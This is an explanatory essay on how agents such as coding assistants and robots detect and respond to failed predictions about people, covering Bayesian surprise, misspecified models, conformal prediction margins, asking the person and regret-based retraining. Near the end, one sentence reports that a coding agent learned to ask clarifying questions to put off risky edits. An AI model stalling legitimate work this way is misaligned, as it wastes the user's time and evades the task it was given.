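Suppose that, before the verdict, the assistant thought there was a 5% chance that the reviewer's standards had changed. Under the old standards the chance of rejection is 0.05, and under the new ones it is 0.5. After a rejection, Bayes' rule gives

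P(changed | rejection) = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.34.

A change has become much more likely, but it is still more likely that the old standards apply. A second rejection would raise the probability of a change to 84%, while an acceptance after the first rejection would lower it to 22%. A rejection is stronger evidence than an acceptance because it is ten times as likely under the new standards as under the old ones, whereas an acceptance is only 1.9 times as likely under the old standards as under the new ones. After the first rejection, it would take four acceptances in a row to bring the probability back below 5%.

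A larger error is stronger evidence of a change, provided the model's confidence was justified. If the old standards had given rejection a probability of only 0.01, a single rejection would have raised the probability of a change to 72%. An overconfident model will make ordinary rejections look like strong evidence of a change.

A large prediction error is evidence of a change only to the extent that the outcome was more probable if something had changed than if nothing had. The exact wording of a reviewer's comment, like the number plate on a parked car, can be very improbable in both cases.

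The 84% depends on two assumptions. The first is the 5% starting probability. If it had been 1%, one rejection would have raised it to 9% and two to 50%. The second is that the reviewer either still applies the old standards or has recently adopted new ones. A reviewer who had always rejected half of such changes would produce the same run of rejections. Two rejections are good evidence that the predicted 5% rejection rate is wrong, but the assistant has to look at older verdicts to learn whether it was ever right.

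### How much old evidence to discard

An agent that suspects a change must also decide how far to trust what it learned before. *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a friend who walks to a café every day after work. Her arrival time varies a little with traffic and workload. Then a new bridge shortens her route, and her old arrival times are no longer a good guide to when she will arrive.

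Their measure, Bayes-factor surprise, compares two forecasts of the same outcome:

S = P(outcome | fresh start) / P(outcome | current belief)

The fresh start is what the agent believed before it had seen any data. If that gives rejection a probability of 0.5 and the current belief gives it 0.05, then S is 10. The share of old evidence to discard is

γ = mS / (1 + mS), where m = p / (1 − p)

and p is the chance of a change between one observation and the next. With p at 0.05, m is 0.0526 and γ is 0.526/1.526, or 34%. This matches the earlier result because γ is the probability that a change has just happened.

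The agent then mixes two beliefs: one that adds the new outcome to everything it knew before, with weight 1 − γ, and one that starts over with only the new outcome, with weight γ. Suppose the assistant began by treating every acceptance rate for the reviewer as equally likely, then saw 18 acceptances in a row. If it ignores any chance that the rate changed during that run, it forecasts a rejection with probability 1/20, or 5%. After a rejection, the full record gives a 9.5% chance of another one, the fresh start gives 67%, and the mixture gives about 29%.

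The same rejection should make the agent discard more of its old evidence where changes are common. It discards 9% when the probability of a change, p, is 0.01, and 71% when p is 0.2.

An exact calculation must track every date on which the last change might have happened, so it needs more memory with each observation. Liakoni and colleagues propose three approximations that need only a fixed amount of memory, and in simulations these did about as well as methods that need more computation. All three assume that a change replaces the old situation with an unrelated one. That assumption suits a new bridge or a new reviewer. But a reviewer who becomes slightly stricter is still much like before, so an agent that used the formula could discard evidence that is still useful.

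### Noise and change call for opposite responses

A learning rate is the fraction of a prediction error by which a learner adjusts its next prediction. If the assistant expects a review to take 10 hours and it takes 20, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the next prediction to 11 hours and a rate of 0.8 moves it to 18. A high rate is best when the underlying situation keeps changing, because old observations soon go out of date. A low rate is best when the situation is stable but individual outcomes are noisy, because a high rate would make the assistant adjust too much to random variation. Psychologists call the changes in the situation volatility and the noise in the outcomes stochasticity.

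Volatility and stochasticity both make outcomes vary more, so a single large error could come from either. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* explains that a learner can tell them apart over time because volatility makes consecutive outcomes more alike and stochasticity makes them less alike. Suppose a reviewer rejects 10 of 40 changes. If the rejections are scattered through the record, the reviewer is probably just hard to predict, and the assistant should estimate a rejection rate of about 25%. If all 10 came at the end, the reviewer's standards have probably changed, and the first 30 verdicts are a poor guide to the next one.

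A learner has to estimate noise and change together, because any variation it attributes to noise can't also count as evidence of change. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, built a model that does this and used it to simulate human and animal learning. An agent that assumes a fixed noise level avoids the problem only if that level is right. If its designers set the level too low, the agent will keep detecting changes that haven't happened.

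People make both kinds of mistake. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, had 2,532 people play an online game in which a hidden bird drops bags of coins and the player moves a bucket to catch them. The bird's movement created volatility, and wind that blew the bags off course created stochasticity. Each person played four rounds, one for each combination of high and low volatility and stochasticity, without being told the levels. On average, people correctly learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger.

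But 349 people learned faster in strong wind, as if they mistook noise for change, and 315 made the opposite mistake, learning more slowly when the bird moved more. Another 526 clearly adjusted in the right direction for both. The remaining 1,342 met none of the strict criteria, so we can't tell from these numbers how common each mistake is in general. People who mistook noise for change tended to report somewhat more anxiety and depression, and somewhat less gambling and compulsive behaviour, than people who made the opposite mistake.

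In a second experiment, 723 people from the same pool played games with only two possible outcomes per turn, which is closer to a reviewer's verdict. On average, they too learned faster under volatility and slower under stochasticity, or noise. A learner without a working idea of noise responds to it in the wrong direction, by learning faster.

### Novelty and surprise

A situation can be new without being surprising. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a kitchen without its fridge, which a flatmate has sent away for repair. The kitchen is novel either way, but it is surprising only if you didn't know about the repair. Something familiar can also be surprising, such as the fridge standing in the bedroom.

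In their experiment, 12 participants clicked through a network of ten images to find an eleventh. Under each image were four buttons, which led to other images or back to the same one. The first search took 118 clicks on average, while random clicking would have taken about 10,000. In the next four rounds, participants needed fewer than 20 clicks. The researchers then secretly swapped two of the images, and the next search took 68 clicks on average.

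The researchers defined the novelty of an image by how rarely it had appeared:

novelty = −log((visits to this image + 1) / (all visits + 11))

After 100 visits across all images, an image seen 30 times would have a novelty of 1.3 in natural logarithms, and one not yet visited would have 4.7. The Bayes-factor measure of surprise depended on how strongly the person should have expected the image after pressing a given button on the previous one. A swap can therefore make a familiar image surprising immediately, but the image takes a long time to become novel again.

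Xu and colleagues compared 13 models of how people chose what to click. In the best one, novelty worked like a reward that drew people towards rarely seen images, and surprise controlled how fast they learned. The learning rate was 0.06 after an expected image and more than eight times that after a highly surprising one. Models without this effect of surprise couldn't explain how quickly people adapted to the swap. Models in which people sought surprise instead of novelty explained the first search less well. People also seemed to use their mental map of the network mainly to notice when something was wrong, and only rarely to plan.

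The study had only twelve participants, and seeking novelty was a good strategy in its network because the rarely seen images happened to be close to the goal. Distinguishing surprise from novelty still helps interpret an error. If a reviewer rejects a routine bug fix after the assistant has submitted a hundred like it, the rejection is surprising but the work is not novel, which suggests that the reviewer has changed or that something outside the model affected the decision. If the reviewer rejects the first database migration the assistant has ever submitted, a 95% forecast of approval was based on little experience, so the first explanation to consider is that the model was wrong.

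### Why chasing surprise can trap an agent

Designers sometimes reward an agent for finding things it can't predict, so that it will explore. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments with surprisal as their only reward. In about 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the agents processed the images, they scored more points than an agent that acted at random.

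The method fails when part of the environment is pure noise. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent control of the channel, learning slowed drastically. The agent could produce an unpredictable picture at any time, which earned it a reward without making progress. This is called the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes it to a confusion between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data removes.

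In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) rewarded an agent for prediction error as it explored a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent soon spent all its time in the random half. After 35,000 steps, its average error on the learnable half was 7.1, about the same as the unavoidable error on random patterns, so it had learned almost nothing. An agent that moved at random had an error of 2.3 on that half.

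Their method rewards the agent only for the part of the error that learning could remove. A second network learns how large the error on each cell tends to remain after training, and the agent subtracts that estimate from its current error. This reduced the final error to 1.9. An older method, which rewards the immediate improvement after each observation, finished at 2.9, worse than wandering at random. The grid is a deliberately simple test, so we don't yet know how well the new method works in richer environments.

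A coding assistant that sought out surprising verdicts would have the same trouble with an erratic reviewer, because the reviewer's decisions would stay surprising no matter how many the assistant collected.

People can be drawn to noise as well, apparently for a different reason. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, studied 57 people exploring a network of images that included a region of 50 images shown in random order. Participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice each could reach only one. Those who had found the 2-franc goal kept exploring the random region for four more rounds with no sign of losing interest. Some who had found the 4-franc goal also kept going back, although they had nothing more to gain. Novelty explained participants' choices better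 than surprise or the prospect of learning something.

### When none of the hypotheses is right

So far the right explanation has been on the agent's list, but a model can also be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters describes how the person really behaves. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that, with more data, Bayes' rule then generally narrows the agent's belief around the setting whose predictions are closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The agent becomes more certain of a wrong answer, the uncertainty it reports is unreliable, and more data of the same kind generally doesn't help.

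An assistant might consider only two types of reviewer, lenient ones who accept 80% of changes and strict ones who accept 20%, when its actual reviewer accepts half. Each acceptance multiplies the odds of "lenient" by four, and each rejection divides them by four. If the odds start even and the reviewer accepts 54 of the first 100 changes, they become 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1, in favour of lenient. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, happens about half the time. The assistant will therefore often be almost certain that the reviewer is lenient or strict, though neither is true, and another hundred verdicts could make it equally certain of the opposite.

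*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) analyses an example of this kind. The problem disappears if the model allows every rate between 20% and 80%, because the true rate is then among its hypotheses. But filling the gaps is not always enough. A misspecified model is guaranteed to settle on its best answer as fast as a correct one would only if its hypotheses also include every mixture of those already there.

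A simpler protection is a "none of these" hypothesis that makes only vague predictions. Suppose the assistant adds one that has a starting probability of 1% and gives acceptance and rejection a 50% chance each. After 54 acceptances and 46 rejections, this hypothesis has predicted the record about 19 million times better than "lenient" has, so it is now far more probable than "lenient" despite its low starting probability. The example is favourable because 50% is this reviewer's true rate. In general, a vague hypothesis will show that the others have failed without offering good predictions of its own.

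Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues built a similar check into a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). In their example, a person pushes the arm down because they want it to carry a cup close to the table, but the robot's list of possible goals doesn't include distance from the table. An ordinary Bayesian robot would start pursuing whichever goal on its list best fitted the push.

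Their robot estimates the goal together with β, the reliability constant in the Boltzmann model. If the push makes sense under some goal on the list, the estimate of β is high. If the push looks like a poor choice under every goal, the estimate is low for all of them, and the robot can conclude that it doesn't understand the push.

A low β can mean that the person is acting erratically or that they want something the robot can't represent. Repetition helps to distinguish the two, because erratic pushes go in different directions, while someone with an unlisted goal keeps pushing the same way. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a listed goal may happen to explain the push fairly well, so that the robot mistakes the mismatch for slight noise. Longer lists make this more likely, because they contain more goals that nearly fit. The robot then needs many varied corrections to detect that no single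 listed goal explains them all.

### Wrong models of people and wrong preferences

A mistaken model of how people choose can also lead an agent to the wrong conclusion about what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who can reach a small reward nearby or a much larger one further away. The person goes for the small one because they don't look far enough ahead to consider the other. A robot that assumes the person plans ahead concludes that they value the two about equally. In the paper's simulations, the robot inferred preferences far less accurately when it wrongly assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational than when it knew about their irrationality.

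No model of people will ever be perfect, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the harm can be large in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. However closely a model matches a person in every situation, there is a possible person for whom the inferred reward would still be badly wrong, with a squared error of more than half the largest value possible.

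In a simplified version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a robot tries to infer whether they prefer high or low numbers. Suppose people who strongly prefer low numbers also especially like numbers extremely close to 0.9. That range is so narrow that they rarely pick from it, so a model that leaves out this quirk is almost perfect. But if such a person does pick 0.9, a robot using this model will conclude that they prefer high numbers.

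This is a contrived case, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the robot's data happen to fall. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that rule it out, and proved that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence here is again Kullback-Leibler, averaged over the situations the person gets into, so errors about situations that never arise don't count. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once an action starts to become less attractive as a reward increases, further increases must not make it more attractive again. For example, somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better.

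Under this assumption, halving the model's divergence halves the limit on the error, but the limit can still be large if c is small. With a divergence of 0.1, the limit is 0.2 if c is 1, but 20 if c is 0.01. The assumption can also fail, as it does in a simple navigation task that Hong and colleagues give. They warn that someone who relied on the limit in such a case could get the preferences catastrophically wrong without knowing it.

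Their experiments were more encouraging. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who underestimated the role of luck, or who were still learning the task. In each case, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a clone on recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the robot's model of the players from a near-perfect pilot towards the clone, the robot's estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

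This test used the clone instead of the players, and the only thing to infer was the pad's position, so it gives limited evidence about richer preferences. The theory also assumes that a correct model of the person would identify the reward uniquely, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't supply such a model. An agent can't use the bound to check its own conclusions, because calculating the divergence requires knowing how the person really behaves.

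## What should an agent do after a confident prediction fails?

An agent often has to act again before it can find out why its prediction failed. A drone has a second or two to respond when a person nearby walks in an unexpected direction, while a coding assistant can spend an afternoon on a rejected change. Depending on how much time it has, an agent can trust its model less, drop its current plan, prepare for a wider range of behaviour, ask the person, or retrain the model later.

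### Trusting the model less

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a drone that shares a room with a person walking. The drone predicts the person's movements with the Boltzmann model, whose constant β normally describes how reliably a person picks the better action. The paper treats β as the drone's confidence in its model. If the person's movements look irrational, the model may be missing something, such as a coffee spill the person is walking around. The drone lowers its estimate of β without needing to know what is missing, and its forecast spreads over a wider range of possible movements.

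The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule after every movement. Suppose β can only be 5 or 0, the drone assigns equal probability to each, and the person chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. The chance that the person takes the worse action is 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.67%, if β is 5 and 50% if β is 0. When the person takes the worse action, the probability that β is 0 rises from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.0067), or 99%. The drone's predicted chance that the person will take the better action next time falls from 75% to 51%.

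The drone regains confidence more slowly than it loses it. The better action is only about twice as likely under β = 5 as under β = 0, so the person would have to take it seven times in a row before the drone again assigned β = 5 the higher probability. Fisac and colleagues shorten the recovery by moving the probabilities back towards equal after each observation, which gives old evidence less weight.

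A simulated drone flew beside replays of 48 recorded walks by 16 people. One version of the drone estimated β as it flew, and two others kept β fixed at 10 or at 0.05. The drone rejected any point on its route where the predicted chance of a collision at that moment exceeded 1%. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill the drone didn't know about, the adaptive version stayed further from them and reached its destination sooner than the other two. When people headed for a goal the drone didn't know about, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

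Surprisingly, the drone with β fixed at 0.05, which always treated its model as unreliable, came closer to people than the adaptive one. One possible reason is that a very spread-out forecast gives every spot a low probability. The danger zone around the person was 0.3 metres wide in a room 3.66 metres wide, so it covered only 0.7% of the floor, before adding a margin for the drone's flying errors. A drone that predicted the person could be anywhere might therefore have classified almost every spot as safe.

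In the experiment, adapting β beat two extreme settings, but Fisac and colleagues did not test a fixed value in between. The recorded walkers also couldn't react to the drone, whereas a real person might step aside or stop to look at it.

A neural network that predicts people's movements has no β to adjust, so *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) widens the bell curve around a network's forecast of what another driver will do. The confidence value ranges from 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged, to 0.03, which makes the curve nearly six times as wide.

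Nakamura and Bansal tested this in two simulated traffic scenes with a car travelling at 21 metres per second. In one, another driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane. With the adjusted forecast, the car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped gently. With the original forecast, it detected the danger at 10 metres and crashed, because it needed 22 metres to stop even at full braking. In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign, and the car detected the danger at 48 metres with the adjusted forecast and 6 metres with the original (a figure caption gives 37 instead of 48). But the researchers chose these scenes because they expected the network to predict them badly, and they tuned the lowest confidence value by hand until the car was safe in both. The test therefore doesn't show how often the car would brake for no reason in ordinary traffic.

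### How long it takes to notice

Lowering confidence helps only if it happens in time. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated how quickly a robot could become 90% sure its model was wrong, assuming the person acted in whatever way would reveal this fastest. In their simulated bookshop, the robot expects a person to walk to the door, and it observes one movement every 0.45 seconds.

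With equal starting beliefs, the time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. That is two to six observations, during which someone walking at 0.6 metres per second covers 0.5 to 1.6 metres. These are best-case times, and it may take longer when the person isn't trying to be informative.

Detection is slower when the agent starts out confident that the person chooses well, or when the available actions are close in value. In the two-action example, if the drone had begun 99% sure that β was 5, seeing the person take the worse action once would have raised the probability of β = 0 only to 43%. If the actions had instead been worth 1 and 0.9, the same observation would have raised that probability from 50% to just 57%, because a person with a β of 5 would often take the slightly worse action. If the actions had been equally good, the person's choice would not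 have changed the probability at all.

In the bookshop, ambiguity depended on the floor plan. Someone in the open space near the door could walk directly away from it, which showed that they weren't leaving. In a cramped corner, every available step was consistent with going either to the door or somewhere else. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that robots should be more cautious around people in confined spaces. They add that a robot can't react quickly enough to unexpected behaviour if the time between its replans is longer than the best-case detection time.

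The same method can calculate the longest time a robot might need to identify someone's goal, and the robot can prepare for every goal until then. In the paper's example, a self-driving car turns left across the path of another car, which may go straight or turn. When the self-driving car committed to one forecast after a fixed 0.33 seconds, it tended to collide if it had initially considered both goals equally likely or favoured the wrong one. When it waited for the calculated worst-case time, the two cars stayed more than half a metre apart on average, although results varied widely. It also got closer to its destination than a car that prepared for both possibilities throughout. However, the calculation is valid only if the other driver has one of the two goals and never does anything very unlikely given that goal.

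### Dropping the current plan

An agent can realise that its partner has changed course and still carry on with a task that no longer fits. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, call this the belief-action gap. They take the decisions at which the agent has correctly identified what its partner is doing, and measure how often it still picks or continues an unsuitable task.

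BayesBeliefAgent, published in August 2026, plays Burrito, a version of the cooking game Overcooked. A language model chooses a task, such as washing plates, and a simpler program carries it out over many steps. Meanwhile, the agent uses Bayes' rule to estimate the partner's current task. When the partner acts, the agent checks how likely the partner's recent actions were under its old estimate before updating that estimate.

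The agent should check its partner's action against its old estimate before updating that estimate. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that its partner is chopping and gives a 10% chance to washing. The partner then steps towards the sink, which has a probability of 2% for someone chopping and 80% for someone washing. If the agent checks before updating, the 2% shows that its plan rests on a mistaken belief. The update makes washing the leading explanation, at 82%, so a later check would miss the mistake because the step is what a partner who is washing would do.

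Because one odd movement may mean nothing, BayesBeliefAgent interrupts its task only when all of these conditions hold:

- The recent actions had a combined probability below 4% under the old estimate.
- That estimate had stayed the same for three updates.
- The agent had given it a probability of at least 65%.
- The agent is in the middle of a task and hasn't interrupted one in the last six steps.

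Goel and colleagues compared this rule with three others, all using the same language model and information about the partner. The table shows average reward and replans per episode in an open kitchen, with two groups of artificial partners. One group had preferences about plating and washing, the other about chopping and cooking.

| What triggers replanning | Reward, plating and washing | Replans | Reward, chopping and cooking | Replans |
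|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contradiction (BayesBeliefAgent) | 1,533 | 2.0 | 337 | 1.8 |
| Every ten steps | 1,490 | 43.0 | 515 | 15.0 |
| The partner finishes a task or picks up a relevant item | 1,510 | 169.0 | 304 | 50.4 |
| A second language model's judgement | 1,480 | 119.0 | 403 | 34.0 |

With the first group, all four rules earned similar rewards, but BayesBeliefAgent replanned far less often. That saves time and money, since every replan requires a call to a language model. With the second group, replanning every ten steps earned about 50% more reward.

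The researchers also compared BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent, which doesn't interrupt a task just because its partner's behaviour changes. In the open kitchen, the two identified the partner's task about equally well, with accuracies of 79% and 78%, but the belief-action gap was 0.41 for ProAgent and 0.20 for BayesBeliefAgent. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the gap was 0.38 for ProAgent and 0.28 for BayesBeliefAgent.

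Another comparison suggests that interrupting tasks matters more than giving the planner the estimate. With the first group of partners in the open kitchen, an agent that passed its estimate to the language model but never interrupted a task scored 1,190. One that interrupted tasks without passing on the estimate scored 1,405. The standard deviations are above 400, so the difference in this one setting could easily be noise, but the second agent also did better in most of the other settings.

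In Forced Coordination, a kitchen where the players depend heavily on each other, the method narrowed the gap only from 0.47 to 0.42, and rewards stayed below 50. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also earned more than BayesBeliefAgent in most settings. Goel and colleagues blame the language model's planning, which better timing can't fix.

All twelve partners were trained programs, so nobody knows how the rule would work with people. One possible problem is that the agent multiplies the probabilities of up to ten recent actions, so the result shrinks as the number of actions grows. If the agent gave each of ten actions a 70% chance, their combined probability would be 2.8%, which counts as a contradiction. People usually vary their movements more than programs do, so the agent might find a contradiction even when a human partner hasn't changed tasks. Comparing the combined probability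 with its usual value for that number of actions would reduce the problem.

### Preparing for a wider range of behaviour

An agent can keep its forecast but put a margin around it, and enlarge the margin after mistakes. Conformal prediction sets the margin from past errors. Suppose a robot forecasts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and 90 of its last 100 forecasts were within 0.5 metres of the pedestrian's actual position. A circle with a radius of 0.5 metres around the next forecast should contain the pedestrian about 90% of the time. This works only if future errors resemble past ones, so it fails when, for example, a crowd starts to hurry.

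Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with such changes by adjusting the margin after every outcome:

α(next) = α(now) + γ × (α(target) − miss)

Here α(target) is the miss rate the designer will accept, and "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. The robot picks the radius that would have covered a share 1 − α(now) of its past errors. The constant γ sets how fast the robot adjusts.

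With a target miss rate of 10% and γ at 0.05, each miss lowers α by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005. One miss moves α from 0.1 to 0.055, so the robot switches to a radius that would have covered 94.5% of past errors. Nine successes bring α back to 0.1. Three misses in a row push α below zero. The prediction set then includes every possible position, so the next prediction can't miss.

That last feature is the basis of the guarantee. After T forecasts, the difference between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

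(max(α(start), 1 − α(start)) + γ) / (T × γ)

In the example, the miss rate after T forecasts is within 19/T of 10%, so after 1,000 forecasts it is within 1.9 percentage points. This holds however people behave, even if they change their habits every day or try to fool the robot.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, not the next forecast. A useless agent that named every possible outcome nine times out of ten, and none the tenth time, would also have a 10% miss rate. A smaller step size makes the set change size more smoothly, but the guarantee then takes longer to become tight. With γ at 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the limit is 181/T, so it takes about 10,000 forecasts to guarantee a miss rate within 1.8 percentage points of the target. In their tests on stock-market volatility, a fixed margin failed badly for some companies, including the mortgage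 lender Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive margin stayed near its target for all twelve stocks.

Later versions reduce this trade-off. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) keeps the miss rate close to the target over any local stretch of time as well as in the long run. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also recalculates earlier errors so the prediction sets adapt sooner after a change.

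Widening the set of predicted outcomes after a failure is more useful for movement, where a robot can keep a slightly larger distance from a person, than for a coding assistant waiting for a verdict. The assistant can only widen "accept" to "accept or reject", which reflects its uncertainty better than a failed 95% forecast but doesn't help it decide what to submit.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) calculates a separate prediction region for each number of steps ahead, although its theoretical guarantees depend only on the one-step forecasts. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses similar regions in a planner that has incomplete information about its surroundings.

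In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the margins helped a robot trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated crowd. Without margins, the robot reached its goal in 92.7% of runs and collided in 7.3%. When it received the margins as extra information, success rose to 94.1%. When training also limited how far it could intrude into the margins, success rose to 96.9% and collisions fell to 2.9%. As with BayesBeliefAgent, the robot gained more when the estimate constrained its actions than when the estimate was only an extra input.

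The safer robot took 17.5 seconds on average instead of 12.9. Yao and colleagues report that it coped better than the alternatives when the simulated people rushed, followed different rules or walked in groups.

A margin can also grow until no route is left. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this problem for robots in crowded spaces. The robot first plans a route on which entering a margin is penalized but allowed, so the planner can always find a route. It then checks every step of the route against the full margins. If the route fails, the robot checks a short list of alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down, or braking while turning. If none of those passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified option.

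The long-run rate at which the robot comes too close to people is at most the sum of the target rate, a term that shrinks over time, and the share of steps on which it missed a pedestrian or had no certified option. In a dense crowd that share could be large, which would make the limit very weak. The margins also grow with the number of people, because the system combines all their forecast errors into one figure. If nine people are each 0.2 metres from where the robot expected them, the combined error is 0.6 metres, and the robot applies a margin based on such errors to everyone. Guo and colleagues report a good balance of safety, success and speed in simulations and with a four-legged robot.

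### Asking the person

Asking the person can settle in seconds what an agent might otherwise need many observations to work out, but it takes the person's time. The coding assistant, for example, thought there was a 5% chance that its reviewer's standards had changed, and raised this to 34% after the reviewer rejected a change. Suppose that carrying on as before would waste 30 minutes of the reviewer's time if the standards have changed, while switching to a stricter style would add 10 minutes to the next review whether or not they have. If the assistant asks and gets a reliable answer, it will switch only if the standards have changed.

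| Belief that standards have changed | Expected cost of carrying on | Cost of switching | Expected cost after asking | Minutes saved by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (before the rejection) | 1.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 34% (after one rejection) | 10.2 | 10 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| 84% (after two rejections) | 25.2 | 10 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

A question is worth asking only if it takes the reviewer less time than the saving in the last column. If a question takes three minutes, the assistant should ask it after the first rejection. Before that, it should carry on without asking, and after a second rejection it should switch without asking. A question is most valuable when the agent is close to undecided between two actions, as it often is after a surprise. But surprise alone isn't a reason to ask, because the answer has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer was.

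REVOIR makes a similar calculation before it asks a question, but language models simulated its users, so its results don't show how much an interruption burdens a real person. Agents may also need a penalty for each question they ask, because Cursor's coding agent learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits.

The agent can also let the person decide. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a rule for switching control, based on the expected future cost of human and autonomous control, the cost of switching, and the person's tendency to override the machine. While the machine is in charge, it keeps control if the person would do only slightly better. If the person's advantage is larger, they are likely to take over without being asked, and if it is larger still, both sides agree on a handover. While the person is in charge, the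 machine takes control only by mutual agreement. After a bad mistake, an agent would have to raise its estimate of its own future costs, which requires some idea of how wrong it still is.

Seeing when a person wants to take over would help the agent. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied 21 chess players who made each move jointly with an AI partner. Every turn, the player decided whether to choose the type of piece or the move, and the AI chose the other. A webcam tracked where the players looked.

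Over more than 1,100 decisions, players mostly kept the job they had. Before switching, they tended to look around the board more. A program that used such signals to predict switches scored 0.56 on a measure where guessing scores 0.39 and perfect prediction scores 1, which is too unreliable for an agent to use in deciding when to hand over control. Moves after a switch were also worse on average. Switching may not have caused this, since players may have switched because the position was difficult, but it is a reason not to assume that handing over control is harmless. The study didn't include questions from the AI, and all the players came from one chess club.

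### Retraining on the errors that mattered

Once the task is over, developers can use the failures to improve the partner model. Retraining on the largest prediction errors may not be the best choice, because many of them, like some of the forecast errors in the soup example, don't affect the agent's decisions.

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, identify the errors that mattered by calculating regret, which is how much better the robot could have done if it had known what people would do. The usual measure is the difference in reward between the best action in hindsight and the action taken, but rewards are hard to compare across situations. In one of the paper's driving scenes, a car wrongly expected a stopped truck to move off and ran into it. In another, the car swerved hard to avoid nearby traffic. The first decision was clearly worse, but the differences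 in reward were almost the same, at 11.4 and 11.7.

The researchers therefore compare probabilities:

regret = P(best action | what the others did) − P(action taken | what the others did)

For a planner with a reward function, the probabilities come from applying the Boltzmann rule to the robot's own options. The collision then has a regret of 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. The formula also works for planners without a reward function, as long as we can compute how likely they would have been to choose each action. On a small wheeled robot with such a planner, regret was 0.31 when a wrong forecast led to a near-collision with a pedestrian, and 0.05 when the forecast was wrong but the robot reached its goal anyway.

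Nakamura and colleagues then ranked 96 simulated driving scenes by regret and by displacement error, the average distance between the predicted and actual paths. The 20 worst scenes on each measure overlapped by only 35%. In one scene with a large displacement error, the model kept predicting that a distant car would change lanes, but this error made no difference to the robot.

They set aside 20 scenes for testing and retrained the prediction model on different selections from the other 76. The table shows results for the three test scenes with high regret.

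| Scenes used for retraining | Displacement error | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 10.83 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 0.386 | 7.49 |
| 20 at random | 0.366 | 7.21 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 0.333 | 3.76 |
| All 76 | 0.326 | 1.18 |

The paper says the high-regret scenes make up 23% of the data, although 20 out of 76 is 26%. It calls the results competitive with using all the data, which is fair for displacement error. For collisions, the high-regret scenes worked much better than a random selection of the same size, but they reduced the collision cost by 65%, compared with 89% for all the data. Both figures are rough because there were only three test scenes. A developer who can afford to retrain on all the data should probably do so. Regret is more useful when storing, labelling or training on all the data is too expensive.

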